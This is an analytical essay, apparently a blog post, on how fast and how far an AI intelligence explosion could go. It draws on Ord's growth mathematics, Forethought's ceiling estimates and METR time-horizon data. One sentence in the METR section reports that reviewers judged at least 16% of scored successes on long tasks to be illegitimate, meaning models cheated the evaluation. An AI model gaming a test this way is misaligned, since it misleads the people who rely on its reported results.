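When growth depends on a power of A, the capability measure, hyperbolic growth is the only kind that is faster than exponential. Ord shows that other equations allow a milder kind, for example:

dA/dt = A log A

Under this equation, the logarithm of A grows exponentially. If the logarithm doubles every year and A starts at 2, the yearly values are 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and 4.3 billion. The growth rate keeps rising, but A never reaches infinity in finite time.

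The reason is how quickly the doublings shorten. With A log A, the nth doubling takes roughly 1/n as long as the first. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so infinitely many doublings take infinitely long, although the first million take only about 14 times as long as the first one. If the logarithm is squared, the nth doubling takes roughly 1/n² as long as the first. Infinitely many doublings then take only about 1.6 times as long as the first one, so the curve goes vertical in a finite time.

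Ord's general test uses the same idea. If dA/dt = f(A), a small gain dA takes time dA/f(A), so the total time to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level upwards. The curve goes vertical if that integral is finite. Growth must also stay positive at every level, because A stops rising if f(A) falls to zero.

This makes it hard to tell from measurements whether a vertical rise is coming, because the test depends on f(A) at every level, including levels no system has reached, and measurements cover only a short range. Ord treats an exponent above 1 over some range as limited evidence for an explosion, and an exponent below 1 as limited evidence against one.

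A log A growth could occur if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rises with the logarithm of that number, because they learn a little from each other's work. Ord finds that the futurist Ray Kurzweil had already argued for this form, on the grounds that a finite world can't produce infinite knowledge. Ord thinks the case is plausible but fragile, since a little crowding or a little more difficulty in finding ideas would return growth to a slower form. A log A growth would matter little if improvement were continuous.

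### Feedback loops take time

AI improves in steps, because developers have to build and train a new system before it can help with the next. The equations so far assume instead that a slightly better system speeds up research at once. Ord compares the stepwise process to a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to travel between them. The steps in AI research can last months or years.

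Ord therefore counts in generations. If A_n is the capability after n trips round the loop, then:

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

If each generation adds the square of the current capability level, starting from 1, the levels run 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. The continuous version is dA/dt = A². With time measured in generations, it reaches infinity after one generation, when the step-by-step version has only doubled.

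If generations have a fixed length, the step-by-step curve cannot reach infinity in finite time, whatever rule is chosen for f. By any given date the loop has run a finite number of times, and each run has added a finite amount. The same holds if generations get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

Ord's theorem states what a vertical rise requires once generation times can vary. If T_n is the length of the nth generation, the curve goes vertical exactly when two conditions hold:

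- The sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the ancient paradox about completing infinitely many steps.
- The gains from all the generations add up to infinity.

If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many generations fit before any date, so A is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite sum, A stays bounded. If the generation times have a finite sum and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many generations finish by a certain date, and A passes every level by then.

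The classic case comes from Ray Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). Suppose computer speed has been doubling every two years, and AI takes over the work of keeping that up. After the first doubling, the AI researchers think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third half a year, and so on. The times add up to four years, at which point speed becomes infinite. This case assumes that λ is 1 and β is 0 in the research equation, so doubling the labour always doubles the pace and ideas never get harder to find.

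The doublings aren't essential. Ord credits Moravec with noticing that successive generations with speeds of 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would be enough, because the generation times would then be 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which have a finite sum. Speeds of 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on would not be enough.

Exceeding one condition by a wide margin can't make up for missing the other. Ord gives two extreme examples. In the first, generation times fall as 1/n, and each generation multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A passes 10^600 after four generations, which together take about twice as long as the first one, but the curve never goes vertical. In the second, generation times fall as 1/n^1.01, and the nth generation adds only 1/n to A. That curve does go vertical, although the first million generations raise A by only about 14.

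The curve that never goes vertical is clearly the more alarming one if the concern is the size of a jump. The theorem classifies curves by their behaviour at infinity, and Ord acknowledges that this classification may fit badly if the model breaks down at some finite level. The theorem is useful in practice because it identifies generation time as something to watch.

Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. If a company releases a new system every year and capability grows twofold in the first year, fourfold in the second and sixteenfold in the third, the doubling time falls from a year to six months to three months, while the generation time stays at one year. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining (the long first stage of training) and later reinforcement learning.

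### How short can a generation get?

The loops in AI development run at very different speeds. Designing a successor to today's chip-making machines takes decades, improving pretraining takes months, and an AI can rewrite the tools around itself in seconds. Ord doubts that the fastest loops could produce much progress on their own, because an AI that keeps rewriting its tools while the underlying model stays the same would probably soon run out of useful changes.

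Training time is the obvious obstacle to shorter generations. Forethought thinks it would probably delay an explosion but not prevent one, because developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. For example, if training becomes 30 times as efficient, they can cut the run to a third of its length and use the remaining factor of ten to train a larger system. Forethought argues that as long as each run is shorter than the last, run times could eventually approach zero.

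Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much retraining slows the acceleration. Its rough central guess is that, without retraining, software must double five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, software must double six times, because one doubling goes into halving the training time instead of making the system smarter. In an extreme case where the pace would otherwise double with every doubling of software, retraining raises the number of doublings needed from one to two, which is a much larger slowdown proportionally.

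The delay also depends on how long training takes when AI first automates the research. In one of Forethought's spreadsheet models, software reaches infinity in about 5 months if new methods take effect immediately. If AI has to be retrained continually, it takes about 16 months when the first training run lasts 100 days, and 10 months when it lasts 30. Training would therefore slow progress more after a sudden handover than after a gradual one, in which developers would already have shortened their runs.

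Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero, and Forethought's arithmetic supports that. On fixed chips, cutting a training run from 100 days to one day without making the system less capable takes a hundredfold gain in efficiency, or nearly seven doublings. A limit on efficiency would therefore set a minimum training time. Developers could avoid this constraint only by finding ways to improve AI without long training runs, which Forethought considers possible.

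Even a short minimum doubling time prevents speed from becoming infinite in Solomonoff's model. Suppose that no doubling can take less than three months. The first three doublings then take 24, 12 and 6 months, and every later one takes 3. After four years, when speed in the original model becomes infinite, it has risen 32-fold in this version and is growing 16-fold a year.

### The four phases

Ord expects generation time to reach its floor before capability reaches its ceiling. If so, and if every generation improves A by the same factor, the explosion has four phases. Suppose each generation brings a 50% gain and takes a year while people do the research. Once AI begins to take over, each generation is 20% shorter than the last until they reach one month. The capability ceiling in this example is a million times the level at which AI began to take over.

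| Phase | Generation time | Growth per year | Total gain since the handover began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-speed exponential | 12 months | 1.5-fold | None yet |
| Acceleration | Falls from 12 months to 1 | Rises from 1.5-fold to 130-fold | About 86-fold after 44 months |
| Machine-speed exponential | 1 month | 130-fold | Close to a millionfold after about 5½ years |
| Plateau | 1 month | Falls to nothing | A millionfold |

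Only the acceleration phase is faster than exponential, and it ends because generations can't get any shorter. The machine-speed phase ends because capability is nearing its ceiling, and from there the curve is an ordinary logistic.

The third phase is exponential only because of the assumption that each generation brings the same percentage gain, which Ord calls quite plausible. In the research equation with m at 1.2, the AI workforce grows faster than ideas get harder to find, so the gain per generation would keep rising after the generation time had reached its floor. Growth would keep accelerating, though without going vertical, until the ceiling began to slow it. With m below 1, growth would slow from the start of the phase. If each generation added a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, growth would become linear.

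The plateau is the least controversial part. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) also expect frictions to bend hyperbolic growth into an S-curve well before infinity, but they say nobody knows at what point. Ord lists several kinds of ceiling, from the limits of silicon chips to those of intelligence itself, and the explosion stops at whichever it reaches first.

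In the illustration, the ceiling limits the total gain to 6 OOMs, or 34 years of progress at the earlier pace. Generation time doesn't change that total, but it strongly affects how abruptly the gain arrives. With a minimum generation time of one month, the last thousandfold of the gain takes about a year and a half, leaving aside the slowdown near the ceiling. With a minimum of three months, it takes more than four years, and the entire gain takes ten.

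Generation time therefore also affects the size of the jump over a fixed period. Five years after the handover begins, capability has risen about 57,000-fold with one-month generations but only 290-fold with three-month generations, although both curves approach the same plateau.

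## Can the data show where the curve will bend?

If AI progress follows an S-curve, early measurements contain very little information about when it will flatten. On a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate is only 1% below its starting value when capability reaches 1% of the ceiling, and 10% below at 10%.

Measurement error easily hides differences of that size. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a web page that tracks METR's published files, reports that METR's time horizons have doubled about every 129 days since 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. The table shows how a doubling time that started at 129 days would lengthen as the time horizons approached a ceiling.

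| Share of the ceiling reached | Doubling time | Time until the inflection point |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 days | 28 months |
| 5% | 136 days | 18 months |
| 10% | 143 days | 13 months |
| 20% | 161 days | 8 months |
| 50% | 258 days | None |

The doubling time rises above METR's interval when the curve reaches about a fifth of its ceiling, eight months before the inflection point. In practice, this sign of a slowdown would appear later, because METR's figure is an average over several years, most of them before the slowdown.

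Estimates of the ceiling itself are worse. The ratio of a logistic curve to the exponential it started out as is exactly 1 − A/K, where A is the current level and K is the ceiling. A measure at 10% of its ceiling is therefore 10% below the exponential, and the ceiling equals the current level divided by the shortfall. If the best model has a horizon of 12 hours, a 10% shortfall implies a ceiling of 120 hours, and a 1% shortfall implies 1,200 hours. If the model is on or above the exponential, there is no sign of a ceiling. METR says its estimate of a single model's horizon is often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Averaging over many models helps, but they all take the same tests, so some errors don't cancel.

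METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives two reasons for not fitting a logistic curve over time. The first, that METR has seen no evidence of growth slowing, is weak because a logistic curve with a distant ceiling fits steady growth just as well as an exponential does. The better reason is that when only the left side of the curve is available, small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes".

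### A sigmoid through METR's data

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues challenged METR's original paper, Kwa, West and colleagues' *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They used least squares to fit a logistic curve to the horizons of the 15 models that METR counted as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

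The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, so the sigmoid typically missed by about 5 minutes and the exponential by about 18. Much of this large gap comes from how the error was measured.

Ge and colleagues measured errors in raw minutes. In the data METR had then, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 5 minutes and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 173 minutes. Missing GPT-4 by a factor of two adds about 29 to the sum of squared errors, while missing Codex-Max by a tenth adds about 300. The fitted curve therefore depends mostly on the newest few models, and the doublings of earlier years hardly affect it. METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, where a factor of two counts the same at every level, so its curve was bound to do worse on a test in raw minutes. The sigmoid also has three adjustable numbers while the exponential has two, and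 they scored both curves on the data used to fit them.

They also fitted their two-part model of base ability and reasoning, and the results show how much the fitting method matters. With S-curves for both parts the error was 204, and with exponentials for both it was 2,875. METR's plain exponential, which had an error of 340, is a special case of the two-exponential version in which reasoning has no effect. The two-exponential version would therefore have had an error of at most 340 if it had been fitted to minimize that error. It was instead fitted to match the pass/fail results on individual tasks, so the 2,875 is poor evidence against exponential growth.

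The two-part model places the inflection point for base models at 21 November 2024 and for reasoning at 6 June 2026. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They say that comparing errors across the models isn't fair, that continued exponential growth is plausible, and that data alone can't rule out either view. They wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, and they make a good case for that.

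### What the next models did

METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its page on 20 February 2026, eleven days after the preprint's date. It first reported a horizon of about 14.5 hours and corrected this to 12 hours in March after finding a mistake in its statistics.

The fitted sigmoid has its inflection point around June 2025, and its ceiling is twice its level at that point. METR's figures for models released around then were 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 109 minutes for Grok 4, so the ceiling must have been somewhere between three and four hours. METR's newer task set gives longer horizons for some of the same models, which would raise the ceiling to around five hours, still less than half of twelve hours.

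Astral Codex Ten ranks the paper first in a mock hall of fame for misidentified sigmoids. That seems a little harsh, because the two-part model had not yet diverged from METR's exponential, and people who extrapolated the exponential also came out too low. In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra went higher because growth might have sped up. Seven weeks later, the forecast already looked much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

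The flattening that the two-part model predicted for the second half of 2026 hasn't appeared either. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newest evaluations in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse on work that needed judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

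This only partly tests the forecast. A curve that passed its inflection point in June would still be rising steeply in November. The new tasks also change what METR is measuring.

### The limits of METR's tasks

A slowdown at long horizons would be hard to recognise because METR has few tasks long enough to measure it. The version of the test set that METR introduced in January 2026 has about 230 tasks, and none takes a human more than 30 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that 31 of them take at least eight hours, and that METR timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. When METR compared such estimates with real timings, 80% were within a factor of four. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

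Estimates of a model's time horizon can behave oddly near the edge of the test set. METR fits a curve of success rate against task length for each model, and the horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. (This curve is also a sigmoid, but it doesn't describe growth over time.) In a check on Opus 4.6, METR changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the model's results had improved, because a few failures on trivial tasks had been making the curve shallower and so moving the 50% crossing to a longer task length.

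Other reasonable choices change the estimate just as much. Without the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon drops to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model did very well on a handful of public ones. If METR also corrects for noise in the task lengths, it gets between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes, depending on the curve. Those values are close to the top of the sigmoid that Opus 4.6's result was said to refute. Cotra gives a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The central estimate is strong evidence against the sigmoid, but the February measurement alone isn't conclusive.

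Cheating is another problem. Metavert reports that, on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate.

The estimated growth rate is more robust than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty about human completion times through METR's analysis. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Multiplying every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged, but an error that grows with task length changes it and can create or hide a bend in the curve. ErnestScribbler suggests that more skilled people may have taken on the harder tasks, which could cause such an error, but outsiders can't check this without more data from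 METR.

### Four curves through the same points

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis from early 2026, finds that the data also don't show whether growth is exponential. It uses a method from educational testing that jointly estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty. Tasks that take humans the same time can therefore differ in difficulty, which METR's own model doesn't allow.

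The reanalysis then tries four shapes for the growth of ability over time. Ability corresponds to the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line means exponential growth in horizons. A quadratic means faster than exponential growth, a power law can be slower or faster, and the fourth shape is an S-curve with a ceiling. All four fit about equally well, but their forecasts are years apart. These are the dates at which the 50% horizon reaches a month and 125 years, with 95% intervals:

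| Growth of ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

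The rows differ from each other by more than the width of the intervals within them, so a forecaster who picked one shape and reported its interval would badly understate the uncertainty. Each interval is also too narrow even if its shape is right, because the reanalysis treats the human completion times as exact.

It also tested a curve that goes vertical on a definite date, like the hyperbolic curves Ord studies. The estimated date barely moved from the one the analyst had assumed before looking at the data, so METR's data contain almost no information about when, or whether, such a rise will come.

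A METR researcher replied that the reanalysis had left out METR's data going back to 2019, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. The analyst refitted all four shapes to the longer record. They still scored about the same, and none fitted a well-known kink around 2024 smoothly. The replies also dispute the reanalysis's claim that METR overstates horizons at 80% success roughly tenfold. That dispute is about the level of the horizons, and its outcome would change the forecast dates by about a year at most.

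The record is still useful for short-term forecasts, because the choice of curve matters little over the next doubling or two. Under the straight-line model, horizons double every 4.3 months (interval 3.7 to 5.1), which agrees with METR's estimate.

### Bends called too early and too late

Forecasters have repeatedly predicted bends that didn't come. Alongside the solar forecasts, Astral Codex Ten shows the United Nations' projections for countries with falling birth rates. In each new edition, the UN projected that the decline would soon level off, but birth rates kept falling at much the same pace. The decline has to stop eventually, and may have recently stopped in South Korea, but knowing that it must stop wasn't enough to predict when.

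These are hand-picked failures, all in one direction, and a critic of exponentials could collect examples of the opposite kind, such as the airspeed record. Someone who extended its earlier growth of about 7% a year from the 1956 record would have predicted about 3,350 km/h for 1965, close to the actual record of 3,332 km/h. The same growth rate gives about 7,000 km/h for 1976, twice the true figure, and over 200,000 km/h for 2026, about five times Earth's escape velocity.

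Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts of technology costs are better evidence than either collection of failed forecasts because they include successes too. The hindcasts held up for about a decade, then became slightly too optimistic. So an early bend is a poor default assumption for a well-measured trend that is a few years old. Assuming the trend will continue is a better default, though it becomes less reliable further into the future.

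### Lindy's law

Astral Codex Ten suggests that people who don't trust any model of what drives AI progress fall back on Lindy's law and expect a trend to continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

If an observer arrives at a random moment in the life of a trend, there is a one in ten chance that they arrive in its first tenth, in which case the trend's total lifespan will be at least ten times its present age. In general, if the trend is T years old, the chance that it lasts more than t years in total is T/t, which is a power law with a tail exponent of 1.

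Astral Codex Ten dates the current era of AI from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance that it lasts at least another two years is 7/9, which leaves a 22% chance that it ends sooner. There is a 50% chance that it lasts at least another seven years, a 25% chance of at least 21 more, and a 10% chance of at least 63 more. Seven more years is the median, although the essay says the trend will last that long "on average"; with a tail exponent of 1, the mean is infinite.

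The 22% depends heavily on the starting date. According to the essay, a trend's age should be counted from the last time it changed shape, and by METR's measurements this trend has changed since 2019. Horizons doubled every 196 days over the whole period from 2019, every 131 days from 2023, and every 89 days from 2024. METR cautions that its choice of tasks affects these figures, but if growth did speed up in 2024, the current trend was about two years old when the essay appeared. The law then gives a 50% chance of a change within two more years, though that change could be a further speedup rather than a slowdown.

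The tail exponent matters about as much. A seven-year-old trend has a 40% chance of ending within two years if the exponent is 2, and a 12% chance if it is one half. An exponent of 1 follows only if the observer arrives at random, but people start asking when a trend will end once it has become dramatic. On an ordinary chart, an S-curve looks most dramatic around its inflection point, so the people asking may be further along the curve than random observers would be.

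Lindy's law also fails for things that wear out. A healthy 80-year-old, for example, does not have an even chance of reaching 160. Under the law, a trend's risk of ending within the next year falls as the trend ages, from about one in eight at seven years to about one in fifteen at fourteen. That would be odd for a trend that relies on companies spending more each year than the last. Astral Codex Ten offers the law only for conditions of true ignorance, and anyone with decent information about spending, chips or electricity is better off using that information.

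### When the curve bends upwards

In November 2026, OpenAI published the *pretraining loss* of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code, a record of AI progress that doesn't depend on tasks. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, so lower is better.

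Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures for METR. The loss fell by 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the probability given to the correct continuation rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

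Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, although they were released almost three years apart. Anyone who had fitted an S-curve to this record at the end of 2025 would have found a ceiling, but the break would have disproved it within months.

Capability also kept rising during the flat years. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3. The two models had nearly equal losses, but o3 scored 149 on a capability scale where GPT-4o scored 127. Reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, accounts for much of that difference. Pretraining loss leaves out that stage, as Anthropic's chief science officer stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Stacked S-curves would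 produce a similar pattern, with one component stalled while another climbed. Unlike in Ge and colleagues' paper, however, the stalled component started moving again.

The cause of the break is less clear. The commenter gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If that is right, the steep slope is mostly catching up and won't last. The two slopes together imply an average fall of a little under 0.05 a year from late 2022 to November 2026, which is about twice the earlier pace and a much smaller acceleration than sevenfold.

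Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but grants it's possible, because OpenAI's sample of code is small and GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4.

Two broader capability indices, Epoch AI's ECI and METR's MCI, stayed on trend while OpenAI's loss departed from its earlier trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note of 5 December on this mismatch. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as long chains of reasoning. A model that predicts text better may not gain as much from thinking at length.

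An upward bend is as hard to interpret as a downward one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the speedup. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) offers another explanation. OpenAI's progress on the ECI also roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. AI agents were then too weak to have helped much. Anthropic's speedup came a year later and looks much the same, so the same technique may have caused it.

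A new technique raises the pace once or temporarily, whereas a feedback loop should keep raising it. One doubling per company is consistent with both explanations. Whether an acceleration appears also depends on which tests are in the record. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, but none on an index built from WeirdML, a test that allows a model only five attempts at working code and no outside tools.

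### Task lengths in real work

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the strongest recent case that the exponentials are misleading. It compares figures that OpenAI and Google have released on how well their models handle the companies' own work with the time horizons that METR-style extrapolation would give for the same models at 80% success. The extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September 2026, extrapolation gives 26.7 hours, while the internal figures work out at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

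Much of this gap is to be expected because METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judge the whole result. Naam's comparison also uses horizons inferred from ECI scores rather than METR's direct measurements. One objection Naam answers is that some real tasks may be impossible. Such tasks could severely distort an 80% horizon. If a quarter of the requests at every length were impossible, a perfect system would succeed 75% of the time and would have no 80% horizon.

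Even taken at face value, a constant 33-fold gap between the benchmark and real work would delay the curve, not bend it. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so real work would follow the same exponential about 21 months behind the benchmark. That delay would matter a great deal for predicting when an intelligence explosion might happen, but it would not lower the ceiling on capability.

Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated horizons did. If that continues, people who extended METR's line to real work will have made the same mistake as the airspeed forecaster of 1956. So far the evidence covers four months, or about one doubling on METR's trend.

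## How far away are the ceilings?

World population and the number of transistors on a chip both grew fast in the twentieth century. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) gives figures for both. Population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous 1960 model predicted that it would reach infinity in 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that it would flatten at around 11 billion. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of 33 million. Both quantities must have a ceiling, but population in 1975 was within half an order of magnitude of its projected ceiling, while transistor counts in 1972 were at least 7.5 orders of magnitude below theirs.

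An S-curve therefore implies a small jump only if the ceiling is close to the starting point. Early data provide almost no information about that distance, so people have to estimate it by looking at what would stop the growth.

### Six kinds of ceiling

Ord lists six ceilings, at very different heights. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner has to run experiments to learn facts about the world, and still loses a game if the opponent starts with a large enough advantage. It also couldn't predict chaotic systems far ahead. If the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only 20 days.

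Intelligence per unit of resources has a lower ceiling than total intelligence. A civilisation confined to the solar system has one star, and so roughly 11 orders of magnitude less energy than one that could use all of the galaxy's stars, which number about 200 billion. Spreading out takes a long time, and the volume within reach grows only as the cube of travel time.

The type of technology sets two more ceilings. The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best computer that physics allows, and the best possible neural network may be far worse than the best program for the same chips. Training data can also run out. People have written little about skills they can't put into words or the background knowledge a particular job requires, and extra computing power doesn't supply the missing data.

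Finally, the explosion may stall early because of some weakness in the AI that started it. In a discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, a paper by Tom Davidson of Forethought and a co-author, a commenter objected that copies of an AI are identical, whereas each new human researcher brings different ideas and training. The co-author replied that researchers can retrain and find new ideas, and that a company also gets worse recruits as it hires more humans. The commenter still expected a company staffed entirely by copies of one brilliant researcher to suffer from all of that researcher's blind spots.

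Some of these ceilings can move, so any estimate has to state what it holds fixed. A new type of chip, for example, raises the hardware ceiling, much as the jet engine raised the ceiling on aircraft speed. Ord notes that people sometimes assume an explosion would stop only at the limit of intelligence itself, and then picture the resulting AI as omniscient or perfectly rational. Diminishing returns in the research equation can slow progress but never stop it, so modellers have to add a ceiling by hand and choose its height.

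### From the first automated researcher to human learning

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, is the most detailed attempt to choose that height for software. It starts from the point at which AI can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. It then estimates how much more efficient training could become, using the efficiency of human learning as a halfway mark.

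A common estimate is that a person's lifetime learning takes about 10²⁴ operations, which is equivalent to running a computer at 10¹⁵ operations a second for 30 years. Forethought assumes that training the first fully automated researcher will take 10²⁸ operations. The gap is 4 orders of magnitude, which Davidson and Houlden widen to a range of 2–6 because both numbers are uncertain.

Both numbers are estimates. The lifetime figure depends on how one converts brain activity into computer operations, and the training figure is a guess about a system that didn't exist at the time. If developers can train that system with 10²⁶ operations, the same reasoning gives a gap of 2 OOMs. An AI that takes less compute to train therefore arrives sooner but has less room left to improve.

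### Beyond human learning

The brain isn't the best possible learner either. Forethought lists seven ways to beat it:

| Source of gain | Factor | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| More data | 10 to 100,000 | People die before they have learned all their brains could hold |
| More relevant data | 3 to 10 | Researchers spend at most eight hours a day learning their field |
| Better data | 3 to 300 | People learn faster from excellent teaching |
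| Freedom from biological constraints | 3 to 100 | Signals in the brain travel slowly, and synapses adjust only to their neighbours |
| Combining the best human traits | 3 to 10 | People differ widely in ability |
| Better learning rules | 3 to 30 | Evolution searches blindly |
| Better coordination | 3 to 10 | AIs could exchange internal states instead of words |

Only the gain from more data comes from a calculation, which uses the Chinchilla scaling law that researchers fitted to language models in 2022. Under that law, a model should train on about 20 pieces of text for each of its parameters, the numbers it adjusts as it learns. If synapses count as parameters, the brain has about 10¹⁴ of them. At one data point a second, it takes in about 10⁹ data points in 30 years, about two million times fewer than the law recommends. A smaller model trained on far more data could match the brain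 with about 4.5 orders of magnitude less computation.

Forethought warns that the brain may follow a very different law. The size of the shortage also depends heavily on the assumption of one data point a second. At a thousand a second, it would be 2,000-fold instead of 2,000,000-fold.

The other six factors are guesses. Slow signals plausibly hold the brain back, but we don't know whether by a factor of 3 or 100.

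Multiplying the low ends gives about 7,000, or 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs), and multiplying the high ends gives 14 OOMs. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 was extreme and suspected that they had counted some gains twice, so they lowered the high end to 10. Adding the 2–6 OOMs between the first automated researcher and human learning gives a total of 6–16 OOMs. They equate this with 6–16 years of progress, because effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year.

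Double counting should lower the bottom of the range as well as the top. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how much improvements overlap. Combining several improvements to small language models gave a 7.9-fold gain, where multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7-fold, so the actual gain in OOMs was two-thirds of the prediction. The same discount on all seven factors would turn 6–16 OOMs into roughly 5–15, a small change compared with the guesswork in the factors themselves.

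Forethought gives a better reason for doubt. The largest comparable gain it found was in the training needed to match GPT-2, which fell by about 2 OOMs in three years. More recently, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) put the improvement from 2019 to 2026 at a factor of 700, or nearly 3 OOMs. Even the low end of the estimate is twice as many OOMs.

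However, this record is too short to be strong evidence. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and at that rate a gain of 6 OOMs would take over twelve years. Also, the GPT-2 figures measure the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability, whereas Davidson and Houlden ask how much ability developers could get from a fixed amount of training.

A more serious weakness is that the range rules out a near ceiling by assumption. Forethought acknowledges that its model leaves out the possibility that current methods stop working soon after AI takes over the research. It also cites Erdil and Barnett (2025), who doubt that a software explosion would last more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress.

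### Better chips, and more of them

Software is only part of effective compute. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published a few months earlier, also considers AI that designs better chips and robots that build more of them. Because effective compute is a product, the OOMs add up:

| What improves | Room for improvement | Running total | Main delay |
|---|---|---|---|
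| Software | 12 OOMs | 12 OOMs | Training a new model (months) |
| Chip technology | 6 OOMs | 18 OOMs | Producing the new chips (many months) |
| Chip production, using energy captured on Earth | 5 OOMs | 23 OOMs | Building factories (years) |
| Chip production, using all the Sun's energy | 9 OOMs | 32 OOMs | Building factories and capturing energy in space |

The 12 OOMs for software come from the same kind of reasoning as the 6–16 range, with 5 OOMs to reach the efficiency of human learning and 7 beyond it.

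The current type of chip can provide only about 2 of the 6 OOMs for chip technology. The rest would require approaching Landauer's limit, the minimum energy physically required to erase one bit of information. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, might go further. The last 9 OOMs come from the Sun emitting about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth.

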